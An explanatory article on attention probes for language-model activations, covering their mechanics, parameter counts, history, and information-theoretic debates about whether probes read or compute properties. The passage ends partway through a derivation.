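# Do attention probes read a property from a language model's activations or compute it themselves?

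## What a probe is and how an attention probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations to test whether they carry information about a chosen property. For a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or the chance that a conversation leads to harm. An attention probe classifies whole texts, and it learns how much weight to give each word as well as what to look for. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, use attention probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer while the model is still writing out its reasoning. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, test them for catching cyberattack requests sent to Google's model. When an attention probe succeeds, the model may already have computed the property, or the probe may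 have computed it from clues scattered over the text.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the standard design, the transformer, the model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to every token's vector in two steps. First, several attention heads gather information from other places in the text. Then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

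An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. A text of 100 tokens has 100 activations at each layer, so a model with 80 layers has 8,000 in all. A token's position is its place in the sequence.

In models that write text from left to right, an attention head gathers information only from its own position and earlier ones, so the activation at the third token cannot depend on the fourth. Only the activation at the last position can depend on the whole text, and even that activation may not contain all the information from earlier positions.

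### Training a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear probes for studying image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a probe must not change the model, so researchers run the model, save its activations and fit the probe to them.

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes z = θ·x + b, where x is the activation, θ has one weight for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z into the probability p that the answer is "yes". Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an example labeled "yes" and −log(1 − p) for one labeled "no", so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

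McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They had GPT-4o write user messages with high or low stakes, ran them through the open model Llama-3.3-70B, and trained probes on the activations from layer 31 of 80. They chose that layer by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical dialogues and mental-health posts.

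According to *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method by Belinkov (2021), researchers take a good test score to mean that the activations represent the property well, or that the information is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Some also treat the probe's success as evidence of how the model does its own task. Researchers usually take a low score to mean that the property is missing from the activations or present in no usable form. Belinkov also points out that the score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as the model, which makes it hard to credit the model alone, especially when the probe is more complex.

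### From many positions to one score

A text has one activation per token at each layer, but a question about the whole text needs one answer. Pooling combines the activations. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the activations of an n-token text at one layer, and θ is a linear probe's list of weights. The table omits the constant b.

| Pooling | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | θ·xₙ |
| Mean | (1/n) Σⱼ θ·xⱼ |
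| Max | maxⱼ (θ·xⱼ) |
| Max of rolling means | the highest mean of θ·xⱼ over any T tokens in a row |
| Moving average | maxⱼ eⱼ, where eⱼ = α(θ·xⱼ) + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 |
| Softmax | Σⱼ wⱼ(θ·xⱼ), where wⱼ = exp(θ·xⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(θ·xₖ/φ) |
| Attention | Σⱼ wⱼ(v·xⱼ), where wⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ) |

Last-token probing uses only the final token's activation, the only one that can reflect the entire text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses it in its main experiments because it ensures that the target information is in the preceding context. Mean pooling counts every token equally, so one telling word in a long document changes the score very little. Max pooling keeps only the highest-scoring token. Rolling-mean and moving-average versions fall between these two, giving a high score only when a whole stretch of text scores high.

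"Max pooling" has two meanings in this literature. McKenzie and colleagues score each token and take the highest score, as in the table. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, take the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens' activations and then score the resulting vector. The order doesn't matter for mean pooling, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average, but it does for max pooling. For example, if two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are θ = (1, 1), each token scores 1, so the highest score is 1. The coordinate-by-coordinate maximum is (1, 1), which scores 2 although no token has that activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this second kind works poorly, which they had reason to expect because a single coordinate of an activation is unlikely to mean anything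 by itself.

### The attention probe step by step

The linear probes above each have one list of weights and a fixed pooling rule. An attention probe has two lists, a query vector q and a value vector v, each as long as an activation. It works in four steps.

1. For each token, the probe computes a query score, q·xⱼ. A high score marks a token that should count.
2. A softmax turns the query scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one.
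3. For each token, the probe computes a value score, v·xⱼ, which is that token's vote for or against the property.
4. The probe multiplies each value score by its token's weight and adds up the results. Training fits q and v together, using only the label of the whole text. Nobody tells the probe which tokens matter.

Suppose the probe should flag complaints and the text is "arrived broken today". To keep the arithmetic simple, let activations have two coordinates, with q = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1).

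| Token | Activation | Query score | Weight | Value score | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrived | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.114 | −1 | −0.114 |
| broken | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.844 | 4 | 3.375 |
| today | (0, −2) | 0 | 0.042 | −2 | −0.084 |

The exponentials of the query scores are 2.72, 20.09 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so "broken" gets a weight of 20.09/23.80 = 0.844. The last column adds up to 3.18, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.96 that the text is a complaint. A mean-pooled probe with the same v would score 0.33, a probability of 0.58, and a last-token probe would score −2, a probability of 0.12. In a real model, attention heads can copy information from "broken" forward to "today", so the last-token probe might do much better than it does with these invented numbers.

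A token's weight depends on the rest of the text. Adding a thousand filler tokens with a query score of 0 lowers the weight on "broken" from 84 percent to 2 percent, though nothing about the word has changed. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with softmax weighting on long inputs and designed MultiMax, a variant that replaces the weighted average with the highest value score.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation in a different order. It first averages the activations using the weights, then applies a linear readout to the averaged vector. In the example, the averaged vector is (2.65, 3.18), and v picks out 3.18 as before. In this form, the attention probe is a linear probe applied to a weighted average, but the weights themselves depend on the activations. The final score therefore multiplies two quantities that the probe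 extracts from the same token, which no linear probe can do.

A transformer's own attention heads also use queries and softmax weights, but each position produces its own query from its own activation. This gives a weight for every pair of positions, and the result is a vector that later layers process. The probe has one query, which stays the same for every text after training. It produces one weight for each token, and its output is the classification.

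Each pair of q and v is called a head, and a probe can have several. Each head computes its own weights and its own weighted sum, and the probe adds the sums. One head might give high weight to words of complaint, and another to words of thanks. The usual multi-head version comes from Shabalin and Belrose, who described it in 2025 for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

**Position bias.** The EleutherAI probe can also give more weight to early or late tokens. Each head learns one extra number, multiplies it by the token's position in the sequence and adds the product to the query score before the softmax. In the example, if the tokens are numbered 0, 1 and 2 and the extra number is 10, the query scores become 1, 13 and 20. "Today" then receives 99.9 percent of the weight, and the output is −1.99, almost exactly the last-token score.

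Last-token probing is a limiting case of attention probing, as Shabalin and Belrose note, and the formulas show that other methods are too. If q is all zeros, every token gets the same weight, which is mean pooling. EleutherAI's training starts with q at zero, so (position bias aside) the probe begins as a mean-pooled probe and changes only as it is fitted to the labels. If q is θ/φ and v is θ, the attention probe becomes the softmax probe, whose output approaches the maximum token score as φ shrinks towards zero. An attention probe can therefore approximate whichever of these simple methods suits the training data. Experiments on whether it also does better on new texts have had mixed results.

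### How many parameters it has

For activations of d coordinates, a linear probe has d weights and an attention probe has 2d per head. BERT-base, a Google language model from 2018, has activations of 768 coordinates, so a linear probe has 768 weights, an attention probe with one head has 1,536, and one with eight heads has 12,288. The constant b adds one parameter, and the position bias adds one per head. If the probe chooses between several classes, each head has a value vector for each class but still only one query vector. A four-way choice therefore takes 3,840 weights with one head and 30,720 with eight.

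These numbers are tiny compared with a model's billions of weights, but less so compared with the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted their standard baseline probes on at most 1,024 labelled texts, which is fewer than the number of weights in a single head at BERT's width.

Some attention probes are much bigger. Kramár and colleagues first pass every activation through a small neural network, then give the output to the query and value vectors. The network uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the probe can combine features within one position in ways that a weighted sum cannot. One layer that maps 768 coordinates to 256 has 196,608 weights, 128 times as many as the plain one-head probe. Two papers may use the term "attention probe" for probes of very different power, so it is worth checking which kind produced a result.

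### Where the design came from

The use of learned weights over tokens predates the term "attention probe". Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, built a system to find which phrases in a document refer to the same thing. It used an attention mechanism to pick out the most important word of each phrase. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, used that mechanism in a probe. They froze models such as BERT and reduced each activation to 256 coordinates. The probe learned a weight for each token of a marked phrase and passed the weighted sum of the reduced activations to a two-layer network, which predicted, for example, whether the phrase names an organisation.

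Their probe could pool only within the marked phrase, a restriction that later probes dropped. If it succeeded on a property that depends on the rest of the sentence, the model must have already carried that information into the phrase's activations. A probe that pools over the whole text could gather the information itself.

The single-head probe over a full text appears in Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and Shabalin and Belrose know of no earlier case. It had a supporting part there. The paper tests sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. Earlier work had credited them with an advantage in probing after pooling their features over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a fair rival that could also draw on all tokens, and the attention probe cut the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probes won from 19.6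 to 8.7 percent. McKenzie and colleagues then adopted the design for monitoring, and the EleutherAI version added heads and the position bias. (The 2022 "attentional probe" is something else, a head-mirroring probe that copies a transformer's self-attention head and predicts links between words.)

The aim of this work was mostly practical. Someone who wants to catch dangerous requests cares whether the probe catches them, and need not care whether the model or the probe computed the property. The difference matters a great deal for a claim about what the model represents.

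### Reading and computing

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe may predict a structure accurately because the representation encodes it or because the probe has learned the task. An attention probe reads a property when it extracts something the model has already computed and holds in an activation. It computes the property when it derives it by combining features that the model has not itself combined.

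Sarfati and colleagues justify pooling by saying that it recovers signal that no single position retains. They may well be right, but this could be true whether the probe reads the model's conclusion or computes it. The model might hold several partial versions of its conclusion at different positions, and pooling would combine them. Or it might hold only raw facts, and the conclusion would first exist in the probe's weighted sum.

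Suppose a clerk has to report how much a customer spent, using only the receipt. If the receipt shows a total, the clerk finds that line and copies it. If the total is missing, the clerk can add up the prices, ignoring the shop's address and the date. Both methods involve choosing which lines to look at, and both produce the same correct figure, so a manager who sees only the figure cannot tell whether the receipt had a total.

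## Why probe simplicity matters: information present and information easy to extract

Researchers have long preferred simple probes because when a probe can compute little by itself, its success is mostly due to the model. Similarly, if a clerk who cannot add comes back with the right total for a receipt, the total was probably printed on it. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers disagreed about whether this reasoning holds and about what counts as simple. Most of the debate concerned probes that read one activation at a time, but the arguments also apply to probes that read a whole sequence.

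### The case for linear probes

Alain and Bengio consider a network that decides whether a photograph contains a lion. The answer is at most one bit, and the pixels already contain it. Each layer can only preserve or lose information about the photograph, so the deepest layer contains no more than the raw pixels do. Yet classification is easiest from the deepest layer. They illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of an image file as hexadecimal codes. The codes contain more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

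Their explanation was that layers make information easier to use, and that a linear probe measures how easy it has become. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probe's error fell from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent after the last block of layers, with improvements at almost every step. Because the probe was of the same kind at every layer, the improvement must come from the network. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a high error is not just bad luck.

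The weak point is the assumption that useful information ends up in linear form. Training pushes only the last layer toward that form, and only for the categories the network has to output. Alain and Bengio themselves call linear separability in earlier layers a by-product. Someone who probes a language model for grammar or deception has even less reason to expect linear separability, as Saphra and Lopez objected in 2019.

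### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. They took probing to be a way of estimating mutual information. Let T be the property (a word's part of speech, say) and R the activation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to state the property to someone who knows nothing about the text. H(T | R) is the number of bits it still takes if that person knows the activation. The mutual information is the difference:

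I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but any probe's average cross-entropy loss is an upper bound on it, because no predictor does better on average than the true probabilities. H(T) minus the loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's worry that the probe may have "learned the task" makes no sense, because learning the task from the activations is the same thing as finding the information in them.

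But the same theory undermines the whole exercise. Let S be the sentence.

1. The model computes the activations from the sentence and nothing else, so R = f(S) for some function f. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing can't add information. Therefore I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. In principle, then, someone could run f backwards and recover S from R. Now S is a function of R, and the inequality gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

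So BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to the activations at each layer and to an encrypted copy of the text. With enough data, a strong enough probe recovers whatever the text determines. Researchers therefore almost always know before they run the experiment that the information is there. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a perfect probe gives insight into language but none into the representation.

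The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. It also requires activations that depend on the whole text, as every word's activation does in BERT. In a model that writes from left to right, the argument covers only the text up to each activation's position. It covers the whole text when applied to all the activations together, which is what an attention probe receives.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments did not always match their theory. They trained neural-network probes to predict part of speech in eleven languages, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector whatever the context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's vectors, because a BERT activation determines the word. In English, part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which the BERT probe left 0.23 unexplained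 and the fastText probe 0.39. But in six of the eleven languages the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe, and in Turkish it left 0.13 bits more unexplained. The probes did not have enough data to find the function that the theorem guarantees. Pimentel and colleagues ended by calling for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not attempt one.

### Information that a given probe can use

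A candidate already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, pointed out that an enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, though they are useless to anyone who can't break the code. Their remedy was to state in advance what the observer can do. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Then define the uncertainty that remains for the best member of the family:

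H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

The V-information from X to Y is the drop in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means "no input", so the first term is the loss from guessing by overall frequencies. V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

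For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each marking whether a different feature is present in the text. All four combinations of present and absent are equally common, and the property is "exactly one of the two features is present".

| a | b | Property | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

The activation determines the property, so the mutual information is one bit. But for any linear probe, the scores of the two "yes" rows add up to the same total as the scores of the two "no" rows, so the best it can do is answer 50 percent every time, and the V-information is zero. Now suppose the next layer adds a third coordinate holding a × b. The property equals a + b − 2(a × b), which is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can bring its loss as close to zero as one likes. The V-information is now one bit,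 and the mutual information hasn't changed. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that such a step creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

This also happens in real models. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured V-information for linear probes in ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two layers above it. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word that governs it, the first layer above the embeddings had 0.99 bits more usable information than the embeddings. The second had 0.81 bits more, so usable information can also shrink between layers. For part of speech, the gains were 0.20 and 0.16 bits. Part of that decline came from the word's identity becoming harder to read. When they also gave every probe the word embedding, so that the gains counted only information the embedding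 lacked, they were 0.22 and 0.20 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used this framework to answer Pimentel and colleagues, arguing that if mutual information makes probing pointless, probing should estimate something else. Pimentel soon moved to a measure that depends on the observer.

A weakness of the theory is that it gives no way to choose V, the family of allowed probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and they deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. If the family is too small, its probes miss information that is present. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the standard warning about this error, which is that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. If the family is too large, the measure again fails to separate information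 that is easy to extract from information that is only present. V-information also assumes the best probe in V, however many labelled examples it would take to find it.

### Charging the probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a property is to extract by its description length. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well lets her use fewer bits for the labels, but she must also send Bob the probe. The description length is the total number of bits for both.

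They computed it in two ways. The variational code charges explicitly for the probe's weights, and charges less for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the probe. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression, and both sides train the same probe on that block. She uses the probe to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, block boundaries t₁, t₂, … and pᵢ for the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, the length is

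L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their activations)

Suppose we send 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits. If the property is easy to extract, the probe might need 0.3 bits per label in the second block and 0.2 after that, for a total of 100 + 30 + 40 + 120 = 290 bits. If the probe has to work the property out, it might need 1, 0.8 and 0.2 bits per label in the second, third and fourth blocks, for a total of 100 + 100 + 160 + 120 = 480 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so a test at the end of training would not distinguish them.

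Voita and Titov tested a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo. They compared its results on real part-of-speech tags with its results on a control task, in which each word has a fixed random tag that the probe can only memorise.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code in thousands of bits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
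| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of ten probe settings at that layer, while description length gave it in none. Description length can also cover pooling. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov used the design of Tenney and colleagues, which learns weights over the tokens of a marked phrase, so the total included the bits needed to learn which tokens to read. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes.

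Description length still depends on the researcher's choices. The variational code needs a prior, which specifies which probe weights count as likely before training, and the choice of prior affects which probes get short codes. The online code's length depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* how much that size can matter. In their example, each input is a string of d bits, and the label is the parity (odd or even) of the sum of a hidden subset of them. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw string. Suppose d is 100 and the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time. A probe on the copy is right 90 percent of the time from the start. A probe on the raw string does hardly better than guessing until it has seen about 100 examples,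 after which it can solve for the hidden subset and make no mistakes. The copy therefore looks better with 20 examples, and the raw string looks better with 10,000.

With enough data, a probe that computes the label from the raw string scores better than one that reads it from the noisy copy, even on a measure that penalizes the effort of extracting the label. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss and counting the examples a probe needs to reach it. The result then doesn't depend on dataset size, but someone still has to choose the target.

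### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) considers a probe's accuracy and simplicity separately instead of combining them into one number. The data-processing argument gives good reason to distrust accuracy alone, and the paper shows that simplicity alone also fails. Its example uses one-hot vectors, which have one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current word and 0 everywhere else, and so contain nothing about context. If researchers allow only very simple probes, one-hot vectors beat BERT at predicting part of speech, because the word itself is the best single clue and a one-hot vector presents it in the plainest way. Taken at face value, this result would suggest that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT.

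"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposes training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the curve of such probes describes the representation. The paper measures complexity by the rank of the probe's weight matrix, by the related nuclear norm, and by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels. It also concludes that part-of-speech labelling is too easy a test. On full dependency parsing, where the probe must recover the whole grammatical tree, the gap between BERT-like models and context-free vectors was wide.

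The method depends on how well it measures complexity, which is a problem for attention probes. For a yes-or-no property, the value vector of a one-head attention probe has rank one, the same as a linear probe's weights. Rank would therefore count the two probes as equally simple, although the attention probe also chooses which tokens to read. The memorisation measure would be more likely to reflect this difference.

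### Complexity relative to the task and the data

Other papers no longer treat a probe as simple or complex in itself. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much an observer with a given prior can learn from an activation after seeing N labelled examples. Under this measure, processing an activation can increase what the observer learns from it, and extra information can make the observer's predictions worse. With very few examples, for instance, the probe overfits BERT's long vectors and predicts worse than it would have without them. With unlimited examples, the measure converges to V-information, or to ordinary mutual information if the probe family contains the true answer. The earlier positions are therefore limiting cases of this one, and Pimentel's own paradox describes an observer with unlimited data.

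Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the data to choose the probe. They score each pairing of a representation and a probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability the pairing assigns to the labels before seeing any of them. Probes that are too rigid score poorly, and so do probes that are too flexible, because they spread their probability over many other labellings. Across 28 tasks, a linear probe was enough for random vectors, but a non-linear one was sometimes better for BERT. Immer and colleagues object to equating linear probes with ease of extraction, and add that even linear probes can be too complex for some tasks and overfit. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more training data and are more likely to learn the task themselves.

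This is the most principled way to choose a probe, but it gives the least help with attributing a result, because the evidence belongs to the representation and the probe as a pair. If a non-linear probe on BERT scores highest, that combination fits the labels well, but the score doesn't separate BERT's contribution from the probe's.

### What linear probes miss

The current case for linear probes usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. Theoretical support for the hypothesis is weaker than its wide use suggests, because the main proofs concern the last layer, just before the model converts its activation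 into next-token scores. They therefore have the same gap as Alain and Bengio's argument ten years earlier.

There are also known exceptions. Some transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. No weighted sum of the activations then rises steadily from Monday to Sunday, although a probe with a separate score for each day could still tell the days apart. Some recurrent networks represent a token's position by concentric layers, and no flat boundary separates an inner layer from the one around it. If a linear probe fails on such a feature, we learn only that the feature is not linear.

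A well-known dispute of this kind concerns Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs and flipping their opponent's. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves to predict the legal next moves, then tested whether its activations contained the state of the board. The activations were bound to contain it in the sense of mutual information, because the moves determine the board. In the first study, non-linear probes recovered the state of each square (empty, black or white) but linear probes failed, so the model seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

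Linear probes scored only 62 to 75 percent at telling black discs from white, as Lee and colleagues recount. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues instead labeled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes scored 99 percent at the model's fourth layer.

The table above shows why. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, and white otherwise. If the model represents "mine or yours" and whose turn it is as separate features, no weighted sum of the two gives the colour, but a non-linear probe can combine them to compute it. So the non-linear probes were computing each disc's colour from features that the model had kept separate.

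This case supports the use of linear probes, since a linear probe revealed the model's own features. But it also supports the use of complex probes. Until someone thought of the right labels, the linear result wrongly suggested that the model had no usable representation of the board. Non-linear probes detected the board, and when the first team edited the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed. A linear probe's failure is only as informative as the labels, and finding the right labels took a good guess about what a player needs to know. For this reason, Lee and colleagues want every claim of linear representation to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

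### Information the model can exploit

All of these measures describe what a probe can do with an activation. What the model can do with it is a separate matter, and philosophers have a vocabulary for the difference. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature, in the sense of mutual information.
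- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with regard to the feature.
- The state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, which a walker can use to find the way. It also carries information about the ink the printer had available, but the walker doesn't use that information, so for the walker the map does not represent the ink. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map uses the map but none of its information.

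Mutual information measures only whether information is present. V-information comes closer to measuring whether it is easy to extract, but it measures what the family V can extract, and the researcher chooses V. A linear probe is a reasonable stand-in for the model's later layers to the extent that they also begin by taking weighted sums of activations, which is why some researchers want probes to copy a component of the model. Belinkov notes that once the activations are saved, probing ignores the task the model was trained to do, so a good score shows only a correlation between the activations and the property. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still caution researchers to think about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

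Early researchers usually gave a probe one activation, or a pair. Hewitt and Liang note that this practice itself limited the probe's complexity, because it left the model to gather context. An attention probe scores each activation with a weighted sum, so it can look nearly as simple as a linear probe, but its family V contains functions of every activation in the text. The selectivity, codelength and accuracy results that gave researchers reason to trust linear probes came from probes that saw one word at a time.

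## What a probe can compute by choosing tokens

An attention probe's output depends on every activation in the text, but the probe can compute only functions of a particular form. The small invented examples below illustrate that form. In them, each kind of token has the same activation whatever surrounds it, so the model has moved no information between positions, and the probe does any combining itself.

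### Multiplying two features of one token

Let each activation have two coordinates, relevance r and polarity p. Every text has exactly one relevant token, for which r is 1, and r is 0 for all others. The polarity of each token is +1 or −1, and the text's label is the polarity of its relevant token. In a product review, the relevant token might be the word that judges the product rather than the delivery.

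| Text | First token (r, p) | Second token (r, p) | Label | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, +1) | (0, −1) | + | (0.5, 0) |
| B | (0, +1) | (1, −1) | − | (0.5, 0) |

The two means are identical, so any probe applied to the mean, whether linear or a neural network of any size, gives both texts the same score.

One attention head with q = (4, 0) and v = (0, 1) separates text A from text B. In each text, the relevant token has a query score of 4 and the other token has 0, so their attention weights are 0.982 and 0.018. Each token's value score is its polarity, so the output is 0.964 for text A and −0.964 for text B.

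Because r is either 0 or 1, exp(4r) equals 1 + 53.6r. Putting this into the attention formula gives, for a text of n tokens,

output = (Σⱼ pⱼ + 53.6 Σⱼ rⱼpⱼ) / (n + 53.6)

Mean pooling would use the first sum. The second adds up r × p, a product of two features of the same token, which no linear probe can compute. If the model had stored r × p as a third coordinate, a mean-pooled linear probe would have succeeded, since the mean of that coordinate is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Here the head computed the product itself from the relevance and polarity that the model stored.

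Probes without softmax can also get this result. A max-pooled probe with θ = (2, 1) scores text A at 3 and text B at 1, because taking the highest token score is a non-linear step. Covariance pooling, which Sarfati and colleagues also describe, records how coordinates vary together across the sequence, and the covariance of r and p is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. Sarfati and colleagues say that mean and attention pooling miss such second-order statistics. That is true in general, but one attention head can still capture one of them, the product of the feature its query picks out and the feature its value vector picks out.

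### When the relevant token moves around

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) analyses a noisy version of this problem. Each text consists of L random vectors with d coordinates. One of them, at a random position, is shifted along a hidden "relevance" direction. The number to predict is that vector's component along a second hidden direction, plus noise.

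They compared an attention-like predictor with the best possible linear one, which can weight each position separately and so has more freedom than mean pooling. If the relevant vector is always in the same place, the linear predictor is optimal. If the vector is equally likely to be anywhere, the linear predictor's error approaches that of always guessing zero as the text gets longer. With ten tokens and the variance used in their plots, its error by their formula is 95 percent of the error from guessing zero, not counting unavoidable noise. The attention-like predictor, given the right two directions, approaches the lowest possible error as d grows, if the text is short compared with d.

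They also proved that gradient descent finds the two directions under idealised conditions. In the proof, gradient descent minimises the error over the whole distribution instead of a finite sample, and it starts on a surface that depends on the unknown directions. For other starting points, they rely on simulations. They also simplified the mathematics by replacing the softmax with an S-shaped function that acts on each token separately.

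Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, restored the softmax and proved that it can reach the lowest possible error. They also tested the product alone, using a "linear attention" that multiplies each token's value by one plus its relevance score and sums the results, with no exponential and no division by the total. When the relevant token is the one with the highest relevance score, softmax can bring the error to zero. By their formula, the error of linear attention is about 0.66 for 10 tokens and 0.93 for 100, where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The product was enough in the table above because relevance was exactly 0 or 1. When relevance varies by degree, every irrelevant token adds some noise, which the exponential suppresses.

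These results describe predictors that work on raw tokens, but a trained transformer may already have done the selecting. Marion and colleagues show this with synthetic two-sentence texts in which only the second sentence's sentiment counts. They trained a linear classifier on the activation of a special extra token that some models use to summarise a text. The classifier scored 50 percent, which is chance, on the initial embeddings, but it scored high in the hidden layers. The models' own layers had found the word that carried the sentiment and moved that information into the special token's activation, so the probe had no selection left to do.

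### Combining features of different tokens

Now let the label be "a and b both occur somewhere in the text". A monitor might use this label to flag messages that mention both a weapon and a target. If the tokens are a, b and a filler 0, the texts aa0 and bb0 are negative and ab0 is positive.

If s_x is the value score of token x, a mean-pooled linear probe scores aa0 at (2s_a + s₀)/3, bb0 at (2s_b + s₀)/3, and ab0 at (s_a + s_b + s₀)/3. The score of ab0 is halfway between the other two, so if both negative texts (aa0 and bb0) fall below the threshold, the positive text (ab0) does too.

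A single attention head has the same problem. Write u for exp(q·x), a token's weight before the softmax divides by the total.

f(aa0) = (2u_a s_a + u₀s₀) / (2u_a + u₀)

f(bb0) = (2u_b s_b + u₀s₀) / (2u_b + u₀)

f(ab0) = (u_a s_a + u_b s_b + u₀s₀) / (u_a + u_b + u₀)

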